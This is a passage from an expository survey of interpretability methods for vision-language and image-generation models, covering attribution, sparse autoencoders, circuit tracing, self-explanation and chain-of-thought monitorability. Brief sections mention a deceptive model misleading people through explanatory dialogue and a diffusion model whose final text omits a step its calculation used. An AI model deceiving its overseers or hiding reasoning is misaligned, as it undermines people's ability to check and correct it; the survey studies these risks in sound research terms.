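In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) found that different parts of a diffusion model help trace different aspects of a picture. They collected 600 images: 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds. They trained Stable Diffusion further on these images, then generated pictures that combined a subject, style and background, such as the Pokémon Bulbasaur as a blacklight painting on a beach. To find the relevant training images, they used gradients from one part of the network at a time. Style was easiest to trace from earlier layers, while background was easiest to trace from particular attention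 components.

Their method therefore learns how much weight to give each part of the network, with separate weights for subject, style and background. There are no correct answers to learn from, so it treats the top-ranked images from an existing method as provisionally correct, adjusts the weights to make them stand out, ranks the images again and repeats. This can improve a roughly correct ranking, but it could also reinforce a wrong one.

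The 600-image test has a similar weakness. It counts the 20 beach pictures as the true source of a generated beach, but Stable Diffusion had already learned about beaches from its original training data. The test shows that the method can find images with the right background, but showing that those images produced the generated background would require retraining.

### Debugging, royalties and copyright

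Debugging is the easiest use to justify, because a developer can act on an explanation and see whether the problem goes away. If a model keeps putting watermarks on pictures of beaches, the developer can look up the influential images, remove them and train again. Even a partly correct ranking of those images saves time. Word maps can similarly help with missing objects or stereotypes. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) uses DAAM to study gender bias.

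Paying artists, or accusing a company of copying them, requires much more than a ranking of training images. Serrà and colleagues suggest that attribution could inform how royalties from generated music are shared, and Wang and colleagues hope it will help compensate people for their work. But, as Wang and colleagues note, a fast search learns only how to rank the images. It therefore can't show whether the top image contributed a twentieth of the picture or a millionth. Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone don't establish copying or a right to payment.

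Even an accurate measure of one image's influence might be tiny, because influence is usually spread over many images. In Wang and colleagues' test, the error rose by 5.83 thousandths when 500 images were removed and by 10.70 thousandths when 4,000 were removed, so images far down the ranking still mattered. Removing one image at a time also gives no credit to duplicates, such as two copies of the same painting. Shapley values handle duplicates better, and *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) applies them to everyone who contributed data, so it can credit an artist's whole body of work.

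Training images that resemble the generated one are easier to find and to show to a court, but they are weaker evidence of what influenced the output. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to describe each image with a fixed set of terms, such as a garment's material and pattern, and then looks for training images that share them. Shared terms are easier for people to understand than a distance between vectors. But thousands of images may show a striped cotton shirt, and the model might have produced the same shirt without any particular one of them. Steerling-8B's search for similar training text has the same limitation.

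Most people can't trace a generated image to its training pictures, because the strongest methods need the model's parameters, its training images and, for a proper test, enough computing power to train it again. *FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need the parameters. It combines image similarity with facts about the works, such as an artist's movement and teachers. Its reported results on a collection of paintings are better than those of similarity alone, but not as good as those of methods that use gradients. FrED still needs the training images. *PXGen* (Huang, Weng and Yang, 2025) doesn't need those either. It measures how well a model reproduces example images that the user chooses, but the paper demonstrates it only on small models of handwritten digits and cars. PXGen is also unsuitable for proving where a picture came from, because the images it finds can include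 ones that the model handles well but never trained on. An artist who suspects that a closed model learned from their work therefore still depends on its developer to run the search or publish the training data.

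## The view that an explanation must describe the internal computation

An attribution score can show that the answer to "Is the mug red?" depended on both the question and the photo, but not whether the model used the mug's colour or something else red in the photo. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to tell such cases apart by studying what information the model's internal vectors hold, which components move that information, and how the answer changes when the researchers alter it.

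This approach is useful for the photo of a green banana. A model that answers "yellow" may not have encoded the green, or it may have encoded it and still answered with the usual colour. Attribution gives the image almost no credit in either case, but a developer would want a better image encoder in the first case and different training for the language model in the second.

In a vision-language model, each input position has a vector called the hidden state, and each layer adds to it twice. First, attention heads add information from other positions. Then a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately and adds the result. Mechanistic interpretability tools read or change the hidden states, the attention heads or the MLPs.

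### Reading hidden states as words

After the last layer, a language model turns the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for text-only models, applies the same calculation at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{score}_\ell(t) = \text{LN}(h^{(\ell)}) \cdot W[t]$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, LN is the model's final rescaling step, and $W[t]$ is the vector the model uses to score token $t$. The top-scoring tokens are the ones the model would be most likely to output if it stopped at that layer.

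The lens works less well on visual tokens, because the model never has to output a word at an image patch. The results are often word fragments, punctuation or guesses about what comes next. In one example, the lens returned "potato" for a picture of the printed word "couch".

In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compare visual tokens with words in context. They run about three million image captions through the language model and store the hidden states of the words at eight layers. Given a visual token, the software finds the most similar stored vectors and returns the words and captions they came from. For example, one patch of a building matched the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories.

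They tested 15 models. They built nine by pairing each of three language models with each of three image encoders and training only the projector. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5. They showed GPT-5 each patch outlined in its image and had it judge whether any of the five best-matching words fit. At least one word fit for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a method that uses the model's input word vectors.

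The older methods understated how readable visual tokens are because they compare them only with vectors for isolated words and fragments, taken from the very beginning or end of the network. Even as they enter the language model, visual tokens are closest to word vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, where a word's vector already reflects the sentence around it. LatentLens also understated readability in three of the existing models, where it seemed to collapse at some layers. Krojer and colleagues reported in November 2026 that a few stored vectors had become the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the picture. After they rescaled the vectors, about 50–80% of tokens were readable in every layer.

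The 68% figure is generous because only one of five words has to fit, and that word may describe something elsewhere in the picture. The gap between the methods is more reliable, because GPT-5 judged all of them by the same rules. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the information these readings describe affects what a model writes. A visual token could resemble "clocks" without any later component using that information.

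### Splitting a hidden state into features

A hidden state usually mixes many ideas, so its nearest word describes only part of it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the mixture by rewriting the hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $x$ is the hidden state, and $z$ lists the activations of thousands of features. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. Each feature has a direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active directions, each weighted by its activation, plus a constant. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Some versions replace TopK with a penalty on the total activation. The features have no names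 until someone examines the inputs that activate them most, whereas a concept bottleneck starts from a list of named concepts.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on image encoders, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In one late layer of the encoder DINOv2, they found 90 features that each responded to every class in a broader group, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to no others, even though the autoencoder had received no class labels. Such features are rare. Across all 40 layers, only 479 of about 490,000 features came within 1% of covering a whole group, although random directions produced just 6.

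### Copying activity from one run to another

A readable vector may have no effect on the answer. Activation patching tests for an effect by running the model on two inputs, copying part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes.

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 28-layer model, 100 pairs of pictures that differed only in their number of black dots. They asked it to count the dots and copied hidden states from one picture's run into the other's. Up to about layer 15, copying the states of the image tokens usually changed the answer to the other picture's count. After that, this effect dropped sharply, while copying the state of the last prompt token became more effective, peaking at layer 23. The number seems to pass from the image tokens to the end of the prompt between about layers 15 and 23.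 Logit lens results fit this account, because the correct number entered the top ten tokens between layers 19 and 26 and ranked first in the last two layers.

Applying the same procedure to one attention head at a time identified 43 of the model's 784 heads as important. In layer 1, many heads drew on the objects' colours and shapes. Heads in layers 18 to 24 turned information from the dots into something that decoded as number words. Later heads paid little attention to the picture and gathered numbers that earlier layers had worked out. The team doesn't claim to have found the complete circuit, meaning the set of components and connections that carry out the behaviour. It considers finding the full circuit intractable in a model this large, partly because some heads act as backups for others.

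The findings had some practical value. Che and colleagues trained the model further on 8,000 simple pictures while pushing the relevant heads to focus on the objects. Accuracy on two more realistic sets of pictures rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Ordinary training on the same data accounted for about 4.6 of those points, and the circuit-based methods added about 3.8.

### Evidence that loses to the usual answer

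*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Depending on the model, the object's usual colour scored higher than the pictured one in 4% to 42% of cases.

To test whether the models had failed to detect the colour, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict it from the hidden states. The classifiers worked early in the network, and almost equally well whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. The hidden states for a blue banana and a yellow one also differed by about as much when the model failed as when it succeeded. This is good evidence that the image encoder had usually supplied the colour, though a classifier can sometimes detect information that the model cannot use.

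When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied all the hidden states from a yellow banana's run into a blue banana's, 60% to 84% of answers changed from "blue" to "yellow". The image tokens, rather than the text tokens, caused nearly all of these changes. This confirms that colour information in the image tokens affects the answer. It doesn't explain why "yellow" sometimes wins when the picture is blue, because the patch removes the evidence for blue instead of isolating whatever overrides it. They also report that the final gap between the two colours' scores predicts a model's success much better than the strength of its visual information does. That is close to true by definition, because they count a success when the correct colour has the higher final score.

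Copying only the last token's state switched at most 1% of answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. The paper concludes that this standard technique for text-only models fails for vision-language models. The dot experiment suggests that whether it works may depend on the layer, since copying the last token's state had little effect before the number reached that token and a strong effect afterwards.

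### Different circuits for pictures and text

Most known circuits come from text-only models, so it would be convenient if models handled the same task in the same way with pictures. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, using three models and five tasks, each with a picture version and a text version. In one task, the model counted either the bananas in an image or the word "banana" in a list.

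For each version, they looked for the smallest set of components that could do most of the work alone. They gave the remaining components activity from a different prompt and measured faithfulness:

$$F(c) = \frac{D_c - D_{\varnothing}}{D_{\text{all}} - D_{\varnothing}}$$

$D$ is the correct answer's score minus the score of the other prompt's answer. It is $D_{\text{all}}$ in the intact model, $D_{\varnothing}$ when every component's activity is replaced with its activity on the other prompt, and $D_c$ when only the components outside the circuit $c$ are replaced this way. If $D_{\text{all}} = 5$, $D_{\varnothing} = -3$ and $D_c = 3.4$, the circuit's faithfulness is $(3.4 - (-3))/(5 - (-3)) = 6.4/8 = 0.8$, which is the threshold the researchers used.

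On average, the picture and text circuits shared only 18% of their components, after a correction for chance overlap. The overlap was close to zero at the positions that held the picture or list, 12% at those that held the question, and 38% at the last token. Yet Nikankin and colleagues could swap the parts that processed the question, or those that produced the answer, between the circuits with little loss of faithfulness, so these parts did much the same job with different components. The parts that processed the picture or list weren't interchangeable.

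This difference helps explain why the models did better with text. The vectors for a picture resembled those for the equivalent text only in later layers, too late to affect the rest of the computation much. When the researchers copied the later vectors back into earlier layers, they closed about a third of the accuracy gap on average, without any training.

The question can also change how a model represents the picture. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put the question before the image and found a direction in the hidden states that marked the objects the question was about. In one example, the question was how many green shapes were in a picture that contained only one. When they added this direction to the hidden states for a blue cross, the model answered "2". This worked in about 60% of counting questions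 and in nearly all yes/no and spatial questions, clearly more often than adding a random direction of the same size. A direction derived from simple shapes also worked on photographs.

This is a plausible mechanism for the cross-modal interaction that attribution can measure but not explain. For example, the model may use the question "Is the mug red?" to mark the mug before comparing its colour with red. The mechanism can't work in the same way in models that always process the image before the question and can't update their representation of the image afterwards.

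### From a picture of Mars to the word "Mars"

Patching shows where information matters, but not how one feature leads to the next. Transcoders help to show this. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to take an MLP's input and produce roughly the MLP's output through a few active features. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained one for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. To trace an answer, they hold the attention weights and the other nonlinear steps at the values they had for that prompt. Everything that remains is addition and multiplication, so they can calculate how much an earlier feature $s$ adds to a later feature $t$:

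$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of one unit of $s$ on $t$, and $h_t$ is the total input to $t$. A feature with activation 5 and weight 0.4 contributes 2 to $h_t$. An attribution graph is the network of all these contributions, from the image and prompt to the output word.

In one example, the input was a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". The encoder cut the picture into 4,096 patches and pooled them into 256 visual tokens. In the language model's earlier layers, these tokens activated general visual features, including one for planets, which in turn activated more specific features for the appearance of Mars. From about layer 20, the team found features that combined visual appearance with verbal meaning. One of these responded to both the planet's appearance and its name,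 and it contributed most of the score for "Mars". The planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither.

The researchers checked this path by suppressing the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switching on features found in a picture of Earth. The later features and the output then changed to match Earth. This supports the trace, but it is a single demonstration, and they ran it with the transcoders in place of the original MLPs.

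Yang and colleagues also traced a mistake in which the model, shown a hand with six fingers, answered "five". A visual feature for hands led directly to features for the number five, and the researchers found no feature for six. They suspect that the encoder didn't pass on a clear enough sign of the extra finger. If so, this mistake differs from the blue banana, where the evidence was present but didn't determine the answer. However, the model may have a feature for six that the transcoders failed to learn.

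*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* covers a handful of cases. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), by a different team, later applied the same approach to captions and reports paths from small groups of image regions to the nouns and adjectives that describe them.

### Agarwal's doubts about multimodal models

In 2025, before most of these results, Agarwal argued that the assumptions behind these tools "do not yet transfer" to multimodal models. He gave three reasons: image and text networks have no common units to compare, the layers that combine inputs entangle them too thoroughly for clean interventions, and influence between inputs follows diffuse paths that don't form circuits. He also thought sparse autoencoders would need either a separate dictionary for each type of input, which would hide how the inputs combine, or one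 impractically large joint dictionary.

The 2026 results contradict much of this. After the projector turns image patches into visual tokens, image and text tokens share a vector space and pass through the same attention heads and MLPs. Yang and colleagues could therefore use a single transcoder per layer for both. Interventions on image tokens changed colours and counts in predictable ways, and small sets of components reproduced most of a model's performance on a task.

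Agarwal's own evidence came from a model that combined text with graphs (networks of linked items). The logit lens returned the same unhelpful words for the graph tokens at every layer. LatentLens suggests that the problem may have been the logit lens itself, though Krojer and colleagues ran their tests only on images.

His point about separate networks still applies to the image encoder. The trace of Mars begins at the visual tokens, and the researchers had to guess what each represented from attention maps that sometimes highlighted the wrong places. Cost also remains a problem, and Agarwal noted that it mostly confined such work on frontier models to industrial laboratories. A university team has now traced a model with 4 billion parameters, but training the transcoders took eight high-end graphics processors about 60 hours. The largest model in the vision-language studies described here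 has 72 billion parameters.

### Features in a picture that is still forming

An image generator repeats its computation at every denoising step, so the activations a sparse autoencoder decomposes change from step to step. Researchers can train a separate dictionary for each step, but then they can't easily follow one feature through the process. A single shared dictionary avoids that problem but has to represent activations from both nearly pure noise and an almost finished picture.

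Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE* (no relation to the attribution method of the same name), adjust a shared dictionary to the current step. Before encoding the activity $x$, they rescale and shift it by amounts that depend on the step:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}) + \text{shift}$$

In tests on the image generator PixArt, this reduced the average squared error on new data from 0.0123 to 0.0102.

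Successive steps are also very similar, so a dictionary can spend most of its features on content that has merely carried over. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, sampled six moments from a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion. A simple linear prediction from each moment to the next accounted for about 67% of the variation. They therefore trained the autoencoder on the activity at the first moment, $a_0$, and on what the prediction missed at each later one:

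$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The matrix $W_i$ and the constant $b_i$ make the prediction from the previous activity $a_{i-1}$. Each feature then covers the whole process but tends to be tied to the moment when something new appears.

To test this, they changed the prompt partway through, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. They then used the five features that responded most to try to infer when the change had happened. They were right for 60% of 1,160 pictures, compared with 25% by chance. An autoencoder they trained on the original activity did no better than chance.

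Better timing did not clearly improve control. When Yeung and colleagues used features to steer pictures, most differences between the types of autoencoder were within the margin of error. They do not settle what each feature means or does.

Switching single features on and off has had limited success. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, tried this with FLUX.1, a generator with 12 billion parameters. They added a feature's direction to the hidden states in chosen areas of the picture during the first five of seven steps. Adding it at every step produced visible flaws. A feature for anime style changed the result for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person", so it worked only when the picture was already developing toward that style. Suppressing a feature sometimes worked, but it could remove only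 small details. The paper gives examples but no success rate, so it is hard to judge how often a feature has the effect its label describes.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to an image generator, using transcoders that account for the denoising step to trace paths through a version of FLUX.1. As with Gemma, each graph holds the attention weights fixed, so it explains the output for one prompt and may not apply to others.

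### Missing activity and unstable features

A sparse autoencoder or transcoder reproduces only part of the model's activity. The version that accurately dated prompt changes captured 47% of the variation in that activity. Yang and colleagues add the missing part to their graphs as "error" nodes, which makes the sums exact by definition, as the remainder does in Steerling-8B. An explanation that runs mainly through error nodes still explains very little.

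Features also depend on how researchers build the dictionary. When Shabalin and colleagues trained autoencoders on FLUX.1's raw activity, more than 99% of the features almost never became active. Rescaling the activity before training reduced this to under 30%. They also compared the autoencoder with a method that builds its dictionary from examples of the model's activity. Both scored similarly for interpretability, but the autoencoder's features tended to represent objects, such as hats and faces, while the other method's represented colours, textures and regions. Either set might describe something real, but researchers can't assume that either is the model's own list of concepts. Rudin's Rashomon argument about equally accurate models seems to apply to equally interpretable dictionaries too.

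### Whether the features are useful

If sparse autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses, their features should help with practical tasks. Olson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on ordinary photographs, using either an encoder's original output or the autoencoder features computed from it, and tested them on less familiar pictures. The table shows the percentage of these pictures they classified correctly, first with the original output and then with the features.

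| Encoder | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

The features helped in five cases and hurt in seven, and the biggest change was DINOv2's loss of almost nine points on artworks.

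The blue-banana study allows a more direct comparison, because Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried two ways of correcting three models. The first added the average difference between hidden states for altered and ordinary pictures, which requires no dictionary. The second adjusted 100 autoencoder features. At their best layers, the first method raised accuracy by 1.4, 3.4 and 3.4 percentage points, and the second by 2.0, 3.8 and 2.0. With 293 test pictures, one point is about three pictures. Adjusting features spoiled fewer answers in two of the models, but on this evidence it hardly justifies training a dictionary if the only goal is to change the answer. The main advantage of features would be showing people what changed, which depends on accurate labels.

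### Labels and graphs that people have to trust

In the FLUX.1 study, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each feature from the pictures that activated it most, then judged which other pictures fitted the label. Like the Mistral model that both labelled and rated Steerling's concepts, it could repeat a labelling mistake when checking the label. A label might also describe something, such as a colour, that tends to accompany the feature's real trigger. LatentLens used GPT-5 as its judge, but its developers compared 1,020 of the judgments with people's. Agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is enough to compare methods but not to rely on any single reading.

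Yang and colleagues had human experts label the features instead, which limits how much they can explain. Their graphs allow up to 7,500 features, and removing weak connections usually still leaves between one and two thousand. Collecting example inputs for about 1,000 features took 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The experts then merged similar features by hand until the graph was small enough to follow.

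The diagram of the Mars example is easy to understand, but people decided what to merge and what to leave out. It has no faithfulness score like the one Nikankin and colleagues calculated for their circuits, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the manual work makes numerical evaluation difficult. Researchers could measure how well the model still produces the answer when only the features in the diagram are active, and check whether a second group of experts would draw a similar diagram from the same graph.

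Until that work is faster and better tested, a doctor who wants to know why a model reported a fracture can't get a trace in time to use it. Developers have more to gain, because they can study a recurring fault across many examples. If a model keeps miscounting, patching can show whether the right number was never present in the image tokens or was lost before the model answered.

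## The view that models can explain themselves in words

A doctor who wants to know why a vision-language model reported a fracture can ask it and get a reply in ordinary language within seconds, without access to the model's internals. Two position papers, one from Microsoft and one from Google DeepMind, argue that such replies could become better explanations than heat maps or rule lists, although both accept that a fluent reply may be wrong.

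### What words can convey

Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, think that older methods conveyed too little information. A heat map can mark a line on an X-ray of a child's wrist, but it can't express that the line is probably a growth plate because it is too smooth for a fracture and also appears in the other wrist. A written explanation can include comparisons, exceptions and doubts, in as much detail as the reader wants.

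People can also ask follow-up questions, such as why the model didn't choose a different answer. Singh and colleagues cite interviews in which doctors and policymakers strongly preferred explanations they could question, especially through dialogue. These interviews are evidence of what people like, which may differ from what helps them make good decisions.

A dialogue can also include measurements. Singh and colleagues describe Talk2Model, a system that lets people ask questions about a predictive model in plain language. It answers by running standard tools, such as a calculation of which features mattered most, so its answers are based on tests of the model. When a language model explains itself without such tools, its explanation can be false in the same way as any other output.

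Singh and colleagues call these false or baseless explanations the foremost challenge. They cite research in which models gave plausible explanations that contradicted their answers to related questions. The doctor could easily check for such contradictions with a second X-ray. If the model says it reported a fracture because of a gap in the bone, it should also report one in a similar X-ray with the same gap.

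### Agentic interpretability

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model act as a teacher, taking the initiative in helping a person understand it over a conversation of several turns. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and adapts its explanations. The person gradually gets better at predicting the model's behavior. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as circuit tracing, which examine the model's internals.

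Kim and colleagues' most ambitious hope is that people could learn from models things that no human yet knows. Earlier researchers had extracted chess strategies from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. Kim and colleagues imagine a language model teaching by setting puzzles slightly harder than the player can solve. Their examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiments.

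They do propose two ways of evaluating the idea, which they call "case learn" and "case improve". Both start with a concept, written as a function $f$ that gives a value $c$ for an input $x$ and output $y$:

$$c = f(x, y)$$

In case learn, the concept belongs to the model. Suppose a model marks some X-rays as urgent, and a radiologist wants to know what it counts as urgent. After a conversation with the model, the radiologist predicts its verdict on new X-rays. The score is how often the prediction $\hat{c}$ matches the model's actual verdict $c$. Rudin's principle about trust requires this kind of prediction. But the radiologist might have learned the pattern from the examples alone, so a fair test would need a comparison group of radiologists who saw the same X-rays and verdicts without the conversation.

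In the improve case, the concept belongs to the person, who wants the model $M$ to follow it more closely. The conversation should lead to a changed model $M'$ whose outputs score better on average, so that $f(x, M'(x))$ exceeds $f(x, M(x))$. For instance, a model's replies might indicate that it lacks a hospital's abbreviations, and a developer could then add them to its instructions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this comparison may only measure improvement in the model, which other methods might achieve more easily.

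Testing people is slow and expensive, so one suggestion is to use language models to play the user during development. Singh and colleagues warn that a language model may score its own outputs too generously, so results from simulated users would still need checking with real people.

### Cooperative models and deceptive ones

Kim and colleagues concede that their approach relies on the model's cooperation. A model that can deceive people could use the conversation to do so, and even if the model is honest, the conversation may not cover an important behaviour. They therefore think inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work, such as checking a model for hidden goals.

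They suggest combining the two in what they call "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while changing its internal activity. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is the mug red?" and gives the mug's colour as its reason. Researchers could suppress the features that respond to the mug and ask again. If the answer and the explanation both stay the same, the explanation is probably wrong. Researchers would then be treating the model's explanation as a hypothesis to test against its internal activity, which is a more modest role than Kim and colleagues give such explanations elsewhere.

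Cooperation isn't enough to produce a correct explanation. Kim and colleagues write that models "do not know why they behave as they do", and compare them to native speakers who form correct sentences but can't state the rules of grammar. They hope that a person's questions will help both sides work out the reasons together. But if the model has no reliable access to the causes of its answers, the two could agree on an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

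### Three kinds of self-explanation

People use "self-explanation" to mean at least three things, which differ in how they could affect a model's answer. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a kitchen with a small mug on a high shelf and a red kettle on the stove. Someone asks whether the mug is red, and the model answers "yes".

A justification that the model writes after its answer, such as "The mug has a red glaze," can't have helped to produce that answer. The model generates the sentence from the photograph, the question and its own "yes", and it might well write the same thing if the kettle had caused the mistake. Singh and colleagues describe such explanations as especially prone to error.

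Some researchers think a justification can be useful even if it doesn't describe the model's reasoning. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose "Explanatory AI", which answers "Why does this make sense?" instead of explaining how the model reached its output. They drew on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. If a system recommends a change of dose, a nurse may learn more from the medical reasons than from an attribution score of +0.12 for the patient's age. Meske and colleagues say such explanations must still be truthful, but need not come from a model's internal processes. The risk is that a language model can usually give plausible medical reasons for a bad recommendation too.

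A chain of thought comes before the answer. The model might write, "There is a mug on the shelf above the sink. It is dark red. The kettle is a brighter red, but the question is about the mug," and then "yes". These sentences become input for the answer, so they can affect it, but the photograph is also still part of the input, and the model could answer from that alone. Researchers can test this by changing "dark red" to "dark blue" and checking whether the answer changes.

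A visual chain of thought adds pictures to the written steps. OpenAI's *thinking with images* (2025) introduced two models that could crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture while reasoning. Such a model could cut out the shelf, enlarge it and answer from the closer view. *S1-VL* (2026) also lists marking the picture and drawing extra lines on it as operations, so a model might put a box around the mug.

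Other models generate new pictures as they reason. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) works with one called ThinkMorph, which alternates between text and images. A model like this could redraw the kitchen with everything except the mug in grey. Unlike a crop, which contains only pixels from the original photograph, the new picture could make the mug redder than it really is, so anyone reading the reasoning should compare it with the original. Even an accurate crop shows only which part of the photograph the model processed in more detail. The full photograph usually remains in the input, so the answer could still depend on the kettle.

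### When the reasoning has to pass through the text

A chain of thought is more plausibly an explanation if the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain why models sometimes need one. An ordinary language model computes each token in a single pass through its layers, from first to last. It can carry a result from the last layer back to the first only by writing a token and taking it as input for the next pass. To solve a problem that needs more successive steps than fit in one pass, the model therefore has to write something down first.

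Opaque serial depth measures how much sequential computation can occur between states that people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first break the computation into elementary operations, each of which combines at most two numbers. Operations that can run at the same time count once, so the depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. In symbols,

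$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u}\, \text{Depth}(f^{u})$$

where $u$ is any readable state and $f^u$ is the function that computes it from the readable states before it. $\text{Depth}(f^u)$ is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can normally find that circuit, so researchers calculate upper limits.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple nonlinear function, which takes two steps. The second layer takes four steps, because adding four numbers in pairs needs two rounds. The output takes three, for a total of nine. If people could read the second hidden layer, the longest unreadable stretch would be six steps.

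For Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a limit of 11,662 steps per token, which is enough for many questions about pictures. In the dot-counting experiments described earlier, the number reached the end of the prompt within a single pass, so the model didn't need to write out any steps. If it had written "one, two, three" first, the words might have had nothing to do with how it counted. The argument for trusting a chain of thought applies to long problems, and much less to simple questions such as whether a mug is red.

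A low opaque serial depth shows that a model's long reasoning must go through the text, but someone still has to check that people can follow that text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines readable states by how a model is built and trained, so that developers can calculate the depth before training starts. By this definition, a chain of thought that turns into gibberish during training still counts as readable.

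### The test case of DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind released in June 2026, shows how much depends on which states count as readable. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in repeated steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position $i$, a vector that blends all the candidates:

$$s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\, w_v$$

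Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at that position and $w_v$ is its word vector. A position might hold 60% "red", 30% "dark" and small amounts of thousands of other tokens, a mixture that nobody can read directly.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth with and without the assumption that people can read the model's intermediate states. It compares DiffusionGemma with the Gemma 4 model it was adapted from, which writes one token at a time.

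| Model | Upper limit on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |

The largest figure assumes 48 steps. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the depth to about a third of that figure, but it would still be far greater than Gemma 4's.

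To test whether the blended vectors contain hidden information, Engels and colleagues kept the probabilities of only the most likely tokens and flattened the rest. Keeping tokens with a probability above 3% was enough to preserve performance on coding, mathematics and science tests. On 800 prompts from real users, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a token within ten places of the same position in the final text, even in the earliest steps. This is a loose standard, since a token could resemble any of 21 final tokens, but it suggests that the vectors mostly contain guesses about the wording.

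Sheffield and colleagues still give DiffusionGemma a high depth because its blended vectors were never trained to correspond to anything a person would write, and because they doubt that methods for decoding these vectors will keep working as models grow. They give a low depth to diffusion models that pass on only tokens. Engels and colleagues admit that their argument is "not airtight" and that different training could make the vectors harder to read. Their result is good evidence about this model, but developers would have to repeat the tests for the next one.

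Readable intermediate states don't necessarily show how a model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. At the fourth step its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 itself doesn't count. Reasoning that appears after the answer can have influenced it in a diffusion model, though not in an ordinary one, so a reader can't tell from the finished text which came first.

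The finished text can also omit a necessary step. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the final version did not show the digit that the calculation depended on.

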